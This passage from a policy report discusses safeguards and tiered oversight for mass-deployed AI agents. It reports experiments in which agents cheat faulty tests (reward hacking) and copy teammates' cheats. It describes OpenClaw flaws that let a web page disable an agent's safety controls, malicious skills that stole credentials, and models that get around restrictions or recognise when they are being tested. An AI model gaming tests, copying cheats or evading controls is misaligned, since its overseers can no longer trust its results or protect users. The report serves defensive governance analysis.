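Agents may also pick up bad behaviour from other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, at least four-fifths of which ran one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The rules forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. An agent could instead submit honest code that failed, or stop and report the problem.

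When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could read their teammates' code and see whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Catching cheats had a limited benefit in one experiment. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat still broke the rule. Agents seem to treat an approval label as permission, but even rejected code shows them how to pass the test.

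Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating could spread. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12% after three rounds.

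The habit didn't always last. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When fresh agents took over with only the earlier agents' notes, 39% cheated.

These experiments can't show how often Muse or Dots would behave this way. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and the agents had a reason to read one another's work. One person's shopping agent normally has no reason to read another's work, but that could change if agents share a memory. Cross writes that, according to internal instructions seen by TIME, Muse shares "anonymized insights across its system", although Meta says each user's agent is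 isolated. Sharing insights could do harm if they included ways to get past a website's restrictions, and not just harmless facts such as which shops deliver late.

Agents also interact with each other in public. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, distinguishes between agents under one organisation, agents under rules agreed by several organisations, and agents in open environments with no central authority. Deployers have less control at each step, and in open environments failures appear at the scale of whole populations. The study doesn't directly analyse dealings between two consumers' agents, such as a Muse haggling with a Dot over a second-hand bicycle. Meta and OpenAI would have to prevent most of the problems in such dealings.

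### When an agent becomes hard to switch off

People who rely on an agent may stop doing the work themselves. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes Dots as assistants that take on ongoing responsibilities, such as spotting an unexpected rise in an internet bill or helping to rearrange volunteers' shifts. If OpenAI suddenly stopped all Dots, some users would miss a deadline because they had forgotten they were responsible for it.

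Widespread reliance on an agent makes a suspected flaw harder to handle. A developer with 200 users can call them before shutting the agent down. With ten million users, a shutdown could do more harm than a minor flaw, so the developer has a reason to wait for better evidence while the flaw affects more people. Reliance can therefore make a correlated failure last longer, even though it doesn't cause one.

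### How OpenClaw spread

OpenClaw is a free, open-source personal agent created by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. It runs on the user's own machine, uses a language model from an outside supplier, and connects to services such as email and calendars. Censys, a company that scans the internet, reports in *OpenClaw in the Wild* that the number of copies visible on the public internet rose from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in the last week of January 2026.

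Other counts are higher. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives 40,214, *SoK* (2026) gives more than 135,000 in 82 countries, and *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of about 500,000, more than 15,000 of them open to known attacks. These counts come from different sources, so they don't make a reliable growth curve. They also don't measure reach very well, because scans miss copies that are properly hidden from the internet.

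Censys found that most of the copies it could see still required an access token, a kind of password. However, the University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* describes a flaw that let a malicious web page steal the token, disable the agent's safety controls and run commands on the user's computer after a single click on a link. Even copies that were not exposed to the internet were vulnerable, because the user's own browser made the connection. OpenClaw released a fix in late January, before the public disclosure on 3 February, and the university knew of no confirmed widespread exploitation.

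The agent's add-ons, called skills, were another shared weakness. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) counts more than 5,700 skills on ClawHub, the main marketplace, and 335 malicious ones. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February investigators had identified at least 1,184 malicious skills from only twelve accounts. These skills stole saved passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data. Publishing a skill required little more than a text file and an account at least a week old.

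MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, investigated four OpenClaw cases from January and February. It found that a single agent could have full access to a computer's files, stored passwords and the network, and could delete files or send data out without approval. Third-party skills ran with all the agent's privileges.

MITRE calls seven of the attack techniques new, whereas Trend Micro, a security company, argues that OpenClaw amplifies existing risks without adding new categories. Both can be right, because hidden instructions in a skill are a fairly new way to steal passwords, which is an old problem. OpenClaw made that problem worse because many people quickly gave a new agent very wide permissions.

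There is less evidence of actual damage than of security weaknesses. All four of MITRE's cases were discoveries or demonstrations by researchers. The malicious skills were real attacks, but their number doesn't show how many people lost something. The security firm SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed copies of OpenClaw to earlier breaches, but that doesn't prove OpenClaw caused the breaches.

### Safeguards that suit mass deployment

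The misuse filters that matter so much for a model like Fable do little against these risks. They check for requests about subjects such as weapons or hacking, but an agent needs no dangerous knowledge to pay the wrong landlord, or to open a file of passwords and send it to a web address in steps that each look like ordinary office work. Filters that check web pages for hidden instructions are more useful, but Dots still need the misuse filters because some of their users may want to misuse Astra.

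Different risks call for different safeguards:

| Risk | Safeguards that help most |
|---|---|
| Many independent errors | Narrow default permissions, confirmation of payments |
| One shared flaw | Staged rollout, diversity of models and software, fast recall |
| Agents copying one another | Separate memories, early warnings, incident reporting |
| Reliance | Partial shutdown that leaves harmless functions running |

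A staged rollout, which gives an agent or an update to a few users first, is very good at catching widespread flaws. If an update would harm 3.65% of users, as in the invented example, a trial with 100 people has a 98% chance of including at least one of them. Staged rollouts are much worse at catching rare errors. If each user has a one in 100,000 chance of encountering a mistake on a given day, the developer needs about 300,000 user-days to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. A trial can also miss a flaw that does nothing until an attacker finds it.

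OpenAI released Dots in stages, starting with subscribers to its expensive Pro plan. This was partly because the agents need a lot of computing power, but Sam Altman, its chief executive, also told Ortiz that a limited release would help the company learn how people use them. On 2 December, OpenAI opened Dots to the cheaper Plus plan, gave Plus users in the US its payment feature, and added the new way to sign in to websites. Adding users and permissions at separate times would be safer, because if complaints suddenly rose, the developer could tell which change was responsible.

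Narrow default permissions limit the damage from every kind of error. Meta's design rule for this, the "Agents Rule of Two", is that an agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties: it reads untrusted material, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. A personal agent that reads web pages, can access the user's passwords and sends emails has all three, so the rule requires supervision by a person or some other reliable check.

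OpenAI and Meta both use confirmation for payments. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that Wallet gives a Dot a payment token in place of the card details, and that the user must review the total and approve each purchase with a check such as a fingerprint. Meta's Muse has a separate monitoring agent called Sentinel, which stops Muse before it moves money, buys something or sends an email, as Mathrubhumi reports. The OpenClaw flaw meant an intruder could turn off OpenClaw's own confirmations, which shows why the check has to be outside the agent's control. Meta's design is better in this respect because, according to SiliconANGLE, Muse can't override Sentinel. But Sentinel guards every Muse, so a flaw in Sentinel would affect all of them.

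Confirmation also makes a correlated failure less likely to cause losses, because an attacker who hijacks a million agents still needs a million people to approve the payments. Some will approve anything that looks plausible. OpenAI expects users to delegate more purchases over time. If that happens as Dots spread, this protection will weaken while a shared flaw becomes more damaging.

Small losses need a different kind of incident report from catastrophes. Someone who loses $12 to an agent's mistaken order may blame the shop, and only the provider can see that 40,000 others lost the same amount that morning. A reporting duty could therefore depend on how many people one fault has affected, even if no single loss is serious. MITRE runs a database where organisations can share AI incidents, which could help providers learn from each other's failures.

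Such monitoring can conflict with privacy. Meta's policy forbids it from looking inside users' virtual machines, although it technically could. Meta plans to offer a version in which only the user holds the keys. That would protect users from Meta but could also make it harder for Meta to find a fault spreading between machines.

Warnings also need to reach agents quickly. In Vaid's experiments, 20% of agents cheated after an honest agent's warning if the system had not labelled the cheat, but 82% cheated if the system had already accepted it. A provider whose agents share a memory should check a new method before adding it, because agents may keep using the method after the provider removes it.

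Using different models can limit how many agents fail together. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which Vaid showed it an accepted cheat, so a mixed population would probably slow the spread of cheating, though Vaid's networks all used one model. Which models resist cheating best may vary by setting, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Using several models also gives the developer more testing to do, and it doesn't help if the flaw is in the software around the model. OpenClaw's users could choose among models from several companies, but the malicious web page worked through software they all shared.

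If prevention fails, the provider needs a fast recall. A company that runs its agents on its own servers can correct or stop them all within hours, while OpenClaw's fix protected only the people who installed it. The same central control lets a bad update reach everyone at once, so the provider also needs to release updates in stages. To make a shutdown less disruptive, the provider could withdraw only the permission involved. For example, if there were a flaw in payments, every Dot might have to stop buying things but could still warn users about bills that were due.

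### Do these duties punish popular products?

A developer could object that basing duties on the number of users penalises a product for being useful. If each user faces the same risk and gets the same benefit whether the agent has ten thousand users or ten million, growth makes nobody worse off. Heavier duties could still raise the price, delay improvements and push people towards agents they run themselves.

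The answer depends on what a safeguard costs. Suppose, again with invented figures, that staged releases, a monitoring team and a tested recall system cost $20 million a year and prevent $5 of harm per user. With 10,000 users, they would cost $2,000 per user, far more than the harm they prevent, but with ten million users they would cost only $2 each. Wide reach can therefore justify these safeguards even if no individual user is in more danger than before. The case is even stronger for correlated failures, because each victim suffers more when hundreds of thousands need help at once. A small newcomer would not have to pay for the full system until it had many users.

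The objection is much stronger against safeguards whose total burden grows with every user. If ten million people each confirm three purchases a week and each confirmation takes ten seconds, they spend about 4.3 million hours a year on it. Adding users doesn't make each person's confirmation more worthwhile. The agent should therefore ask for confirmation when a payment is large or hard to reverse, however many people use it. A repeat order of milk may not need a fingerprint check, but a $4,000 transfer does, even if the agent has only one user.

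The worry that people will switch to agents they run themselves is harder to answer, because duties on Meta and OpenAI wouldn't protect those people. The operator of a marketplace such as ClawHub may be better placed to help. It can't update anyone's agent, but it can vet new publishers and remove their skills. One account supplied 677 of the 1,184 malicious skills, so closing it early would have kept more than half of them off the marketplace.

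## What moves an agent from one tier to another?

An agent can need stronger safeguards because more people start using it, even if its owner never changes it. Owners also add permissions and replace the underlying model, sometimes within weeks. A scheme based on both capability and breadth of deployment must therefore specify when to measure them again, who must report a change, and how soon the new safeguards are due.

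### Fourteen months of an invented agent

The illustrative scheme built from the drone rules sets an agent's tier at the higher of its capability level and its breadth level. The breadth level is the sum of a permissions score from 1 to 3 and a reach score that rises by one for each tenfold increase in users.

Suppose a small company launches an agent that reads household bills and points out overcharges. The company rents the underlying model from a larger developer.

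| Month | What happens | Breadth | Capability | Final level | Who knows first | Safeguards that become due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Launch with 5,000 users, reading only | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 | 2 | The company | Ordinary ones |
| 9 | Users reach 3 million | 4 + 1 = 5 | 2 | 5 | The company, from its own counts | Staged updates, regular sampling for errors |
| 11 | The agent may pay bills | 4 + 3 = 7 | 2 | 7 | The company, in advance | Confirmation of large payments, a tested recall system |
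| 14 | A much stronger model replaces the old one | 4 + 3 = 7 | 6 | 7 | The model's developer, in advance | Misuse filters, monitoring for misuse |

Unless the company has been forecasting its growth, it won't know that it is crossing a boundary in month 9 until it happens. In month 11, the company itself decides when to switch on payments, so it has no excuse for doing so before the confirmation step works.

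In month 14, the final level stays at 7 because breadth had already raised it that high, even though three million people now have an agent that could help some of them break into computers. A company that looked only at the final level would conclude that it had nothing to do. Separate lists of safeguards for each measure would prevent this mistake, and the company would also need to add any extra safeguards for agents high on both measures.

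No single firm has all the relevant information in month 14. The developer has tested the model but may not know that the company's agent can pay bills. The company knows this but probably can't test the model for dangerous abilities. A workable scheme would require the developer to send its test results with each new version, and the company to tell the developer what permissions the agent has and how many people use it. If the developer updates the model under the same name without notice, the company may not realise it needs to reassess the agent.

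### When millions of people get a new model at once

Gradual growth gives a company time to find problems while they are small. The company loses that time when it replaces the model in an existing product, because the new model starts with the old one's users.

OpenAI did this with ChatGPT in October 2026. According to News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026), GPT-6 models began replacing GPT-5.6 in the main chat tab on 7 October for paying customers and a day later for everyone else. OpenAI had released a related model, GPT-6 Astra, more gradually. Hall's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that it went to Business and Pro customers in early September. But most ChatGPT users then got two other models, Sol and Luna, so experience with Astra was only indirect evidence about those two.

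One way to manage a replacement is to test the new model against the old one first, as OpenAI did. *GPT-6向所有用户开放，ChatGPT交互升级* (杨, 2026) reports some of the results. One test measures whether a model respects a restriction or finds a way around it. Sol got around the restriction in 28% of cases, compared with 34% for its predecessor, and Luna in 15.9%, compared with 27%. However, News Wire reports that the new models did worse on some tests of safety for teenagers. A small decline matters much more in a free mass product than in one used by a few thousand professionals.

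Such tests protect people by finding problems before anyone uses the new model, but they cover only what the testers thought of. OpenAI also found that its models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, and often justify bad behaviour on the grounds that the scenario is artificial. It is therefore unclear how well the percentages predict behaviour in real use.

The alternative is to treat the replacement as a new launch and roll it out in stages. Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million users, uses both methods for its customer-service agents. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company runs its full set of tests before any model change, then deploys the new version to between 1% and 5% of traffic.

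Upgrading to a better model can make a product worse. When Nubank moved an agent that answers questions about card deliveries from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, the agent stopped looking up the customer's details before replying. GPT-4.1 had inferred that it should do this, but GPT-5 needed an explicit instruction. With that instruction, GPT-5 failed less often than GPT-4.1 on every test except brevity. The tests also predicted customer satisfaction well, but they measured quality of service rather than rare, serious harm.

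For the bill-paying agent, a first stage of 1% would reach 30,000 people, six times as many as at its original launch. If the new model introduced a fault that occurred once in every 10,000 user-days, the company would have a 95% chance of seeing it on the first day. It would need 100 days to have the same chance of seeing a fault that occurred once in every million user-days.

Stages protect much less against misuse. Someone who wants the stronger model can open a hundred accounts and expect one of them to be in the 1%. When the agent helps that person break into a computer, it doesn't look like a fault, because the agent has done what its user asked. The company should test for dangerous capabilities and have the misuse filters ready before the first stage begins. It can then use the stages to look for ordinary errors.

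*Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a combined approach on a simulated robot arm over six rounds of skill upgrades. Each new version first had to pass compatibility checks and tests in a sandbox, a sealed test environment. It then ran "in shadow", processing live inputs while the old version stayed in control. It could take over only after these steps, with monitoring and a way to return to the old version.

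When the system simply installed every upgrade, 60% of activations were unsafe by the last round. With the staged process, none were, and the system completed slightly fewer tasks, 67.4% instead of 72.9%. About 40% of the faults that upgrades introduced showed up only in the shadow stage.

This is encouraging, but a household agent is harder to run in shadow. A shadow agent can't pay a bill, so the company never sees how the agent would respond if the bank declined the payment. Going back to the old version also worked in only 79.8% of cases where behaviour got worse after activation, and it doesn't recover money the new version has already sent.

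If the new model resists hijacking better than the old one, a slow rollout leaves most users with the weaker protection for longer. A scheme could allow faster stages for an urgent security fix, provided the capability tests are done first.

### Reviews by date and reviews by event

Regulators can require a review on fixed dates, after particular events, or both. The EU's Digital Services Act does both for large online platforms. According to the European Commission's *Application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), platforms must publish their user numbers every six months, and the Commission can require them to explain the calculation. The largest platforms must also assess risks before they introduce any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

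Counting users on fixed dates is easy to check but can be slow to detect growth. The shopping site Shein opened its marketplace to other sellers in the EU in June 2023 and reported 108 million monthly users by February 2024, although it already had many customers as a retailer. A half-yearly count would record growth like this only once or twice while it was happening.

Event-based reviews are faster, but someone has to decide which events count. Kwon and Casper list several for agents inside a company, such as a connection to a new high-stakes system. For high-risk systems, EU law requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in its first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. A change of model is a clear event with a date, but in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue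 that the concept of substantial modification works badly for agents that change gradually, for instance by building up memories or finding new ways to combine their tools.

They propose saving a snapshot of the agent's tools, memory and rules at regular intervals, with automatic alarms if its behaviour drifts too far from what the provider assessed. This combines scheduled and triggered review. They concede that methods for measuring this drift are not yet mature, and conclude that high-risk agents can't lawfully go on sale in the EU if nobody can trace their drift.

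A simpler precaution is to compare each new version with the last fully assessed one. Suppose a rule requires a new assessment when an update raises an agent's score by more than 10%, and the developer raises the score by 3% every month. If each version is compared with the previous month's, no update triggers an assessment, even though the score rises by 43% in a year. Comparing with the last assessed version triggers one at the fourth update.

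Caputo and colleagues have the most complete plan for when to assess a system's capability. They would assign it a provisional tier before its main training begins, based on forecasts from the planned computing power, data and design. Protection against theft would start at once, because waiting for the finished model would leave its early versions exposed. Developers would test again at checkpoints during the main training, when it ends, and after later fine-tuning. With this plan, the company in the invented timeline could have had warning of month 14 well in advance.

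After release, Caputo and colleagues would reassess a system if its capability rose, for example through better software around the model, or if the threats changed. If someone published a way around the bill-paying agent's filters in month 16, the agent would become more dangerous even though its users, permissions and capability had stayed the same, so only the second trigger would prompt a reassessment. To keep the work manageable, they suggest grouping similar older models and testing one representative from each group, though they note that nobody yet knows whether similar models respond alike to new techniques.

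Their plan works less well for breadth of deployment. They want assessors to consider how people use a system, but the events they list as triggers for a new review after release do not include a jump in users or a new permission. A scheme that measures both capability and breadth would have to add these two triggers.

Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, instead proposes triggers based on deployment. The paper is about robots and other machines that act in the physical world. In its warehouse example, a review would start if the robots' operating hours rose by more than 20% in a year while workers' hours on the same tasks fell by more than 10%. It would also start if one platform controlled more than half of the automated capacity in a regional market. Liu describes these numbers as illustrative and untested.

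The form of these triggers is useful for agents. Operating hours reflect activity better than user numbers do, and a limit on one platform's share addresses the danger that a single flaw could stop most of a market at once. A growth-rate trigger needs a minimum size, though, since an agent that goes from 50 users to 100 has doubled without becoming a public concern. But Liu's triggers don't measure capability, and the responses attached to them are notice to workers, retraining, labour protection and competition reviews, because the paper is mainly about jobs and market power. An agent scheme would need to attach its own safeguards to the triggers.

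### Warning before a boundary, and the way back down

Safeguards take time to build, so a company needs to start before it crosses a boundary. How early depends on its growth. If an agent's user numbers double every two months and the safeguards take six months to build, the number of users will grow eightfold before they are ready. For a boundary at one million users, the company has to start at 125,000 and should notify the regulator then. If growth turns out faster, the company can close sign-ups until the safeguards are ready, though this would be unpopular.

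ChatGPT's case under the Digital Services Act shows how late duties can start without early preparation. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced about 120 million monthly EU users in October 2025, when the threshold was 45 million. The Commission aimed to decide by the end of March 2026 but designated ChatGPT only on 31 August, by which time the published figure was 159 million. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* sets the compliance deadline at January 2027, so the strictest duties apply about fifteen months after OpenAI's announcement. This was partly because ChatGPT did not fit neatly into a law written for platforms and search engines. An agent scheme could avoid that delay by making the duties start automatically when the user count passes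 the threshold.

A scheme also needs a rule for moving agents down a tier. Suppose an agent's user numbers go from 1.02 million to 0.97 million, then 1.01 million and 0.98 million. With a single boundary at a million, the agent would enter the higher tier twice and leave it twice, and the company might dismiss its monitoring team and then need it again three months later. With a lower exit threshold of 800,000, the agent would stay in the tier throughout.

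The Digital Services Act uses time for the same purpose. The Commission ends a designation only after the service has stayed below 45 million users for "an uninterrupted period of one year", as quoted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. By November 2025, the Commission had made 25 designations and ended one, so there is little experience of how the exit works. Under either version, a shrinking agent keeps duties that a growing rival of the same size does not have. This is slightly unfair, but the shrinking company has already built the safeguards and only has to maintain them.

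The rule for leaving a tier should depend on which measure has fallen. Lost permissions can count as soon as someone confirms that the agent no longer has access. A lower capability score for the same model deserves suspicion, because a test shows only the least a model can do. Caputo and colleagues similarly want more proof before anyone reduces the safety margin around a higher tier.

It also matters who decides when an agent changes tier. Under the Digital Services Act, companies report their user numbers, but the Commission makes the designation and may use other information if it doubts those numbers. For agents, it would make sense to let the company, an auditor or the regulator move an agent up, but to require someone independent of the product team to approve a move down. That reviewer will get the blame for an accident but not for money wasted on unnecessary safeguards, and so may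 never approve a move down. Requiring a decision by a deadline, with written reasons, would help a little.

### Where the measurements break down

If 600 small companies each give the same agent to 5,000 customers, the agent has three million users, but every company reports a reach score of 1. The best remedy is to count users across all deployments that share a common component, usually the model or the supplier's software. Liu proposes that reports name the system, the model version, the provider, the firm that integrated it and the site, which would let a regulator add up the deployments. The same method would catch a company that splits one agent into ten brands.

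The total will still be rough, because a person who uses three of the products is counted three times, and removing duplicates would require companies to share users' identities. Counting tasks instead of users avoids this problem. It also matters which uses the total includes. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's figure of 159 million covers only users of its search function, which is just part of the product's use.

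A correct total also doesn't put anyone in charge. Each of the 600 companies can switch off its own copies, but only the supplier can repair them all.

An agent might use a cheap model for most steps and a much stronger one for one step in a hundred. The cheap model's score would be badly misleading, and even the strongest model's score may understate the whole agent, as ExxonMobil's engineers found when they rated a system above its components. The company should test the complete agent and treat the strongest model's score as a minimum. It should also list every component and version, so that any change prompts a review. But an agent with four roles and five possible models for each has 625 combinations. Testers can cover the common ones and the most powerful one, but will miss some of the rest.

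An agent company could game the thresholds by closing idle accounts just before a count or testing its model with poor instructions, much as banks shrink for a day to lower their scores. Averaging the counts over the year deals with the account closures. Liu recommends records that outsiders can audit, checks by third parties and regular revision of the thresholds. But auditors can see only what the company recorded, and detailed records of what people's agents do put privacy at risk. Frequent revision also makes it harder for honest companies to plan.

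Once a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, it can't recall them. It also can't count the users, since one download may never be run or may end up on ten thousand machines. The developer therefore has to choose the right tier before release. It should assume that the model will be used very widely and given broad permissions, and that some users will remove the safeguards. Caputo and colleagues conclude that if attackers can strip out the protections, an extremely capable system may belong in an unacceptable tier whatever protections it has, and its developer shouldn't release it.

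That rule can deprive people of models they could run privately and cheaply. It also covers only the abilities that testers can find or foresee at the time, and better software may later make a harmless model dangerous. By then, most of the remaining control lies with the services that agents connect to. A bank can require a customer's confirmation before any agent moves $4,000, whichever model the agent runs on, even though the bank can't tell how many people have downloaded that model. Such checks don't stop an attacker who runs the model on a private machine to look for software flaws.
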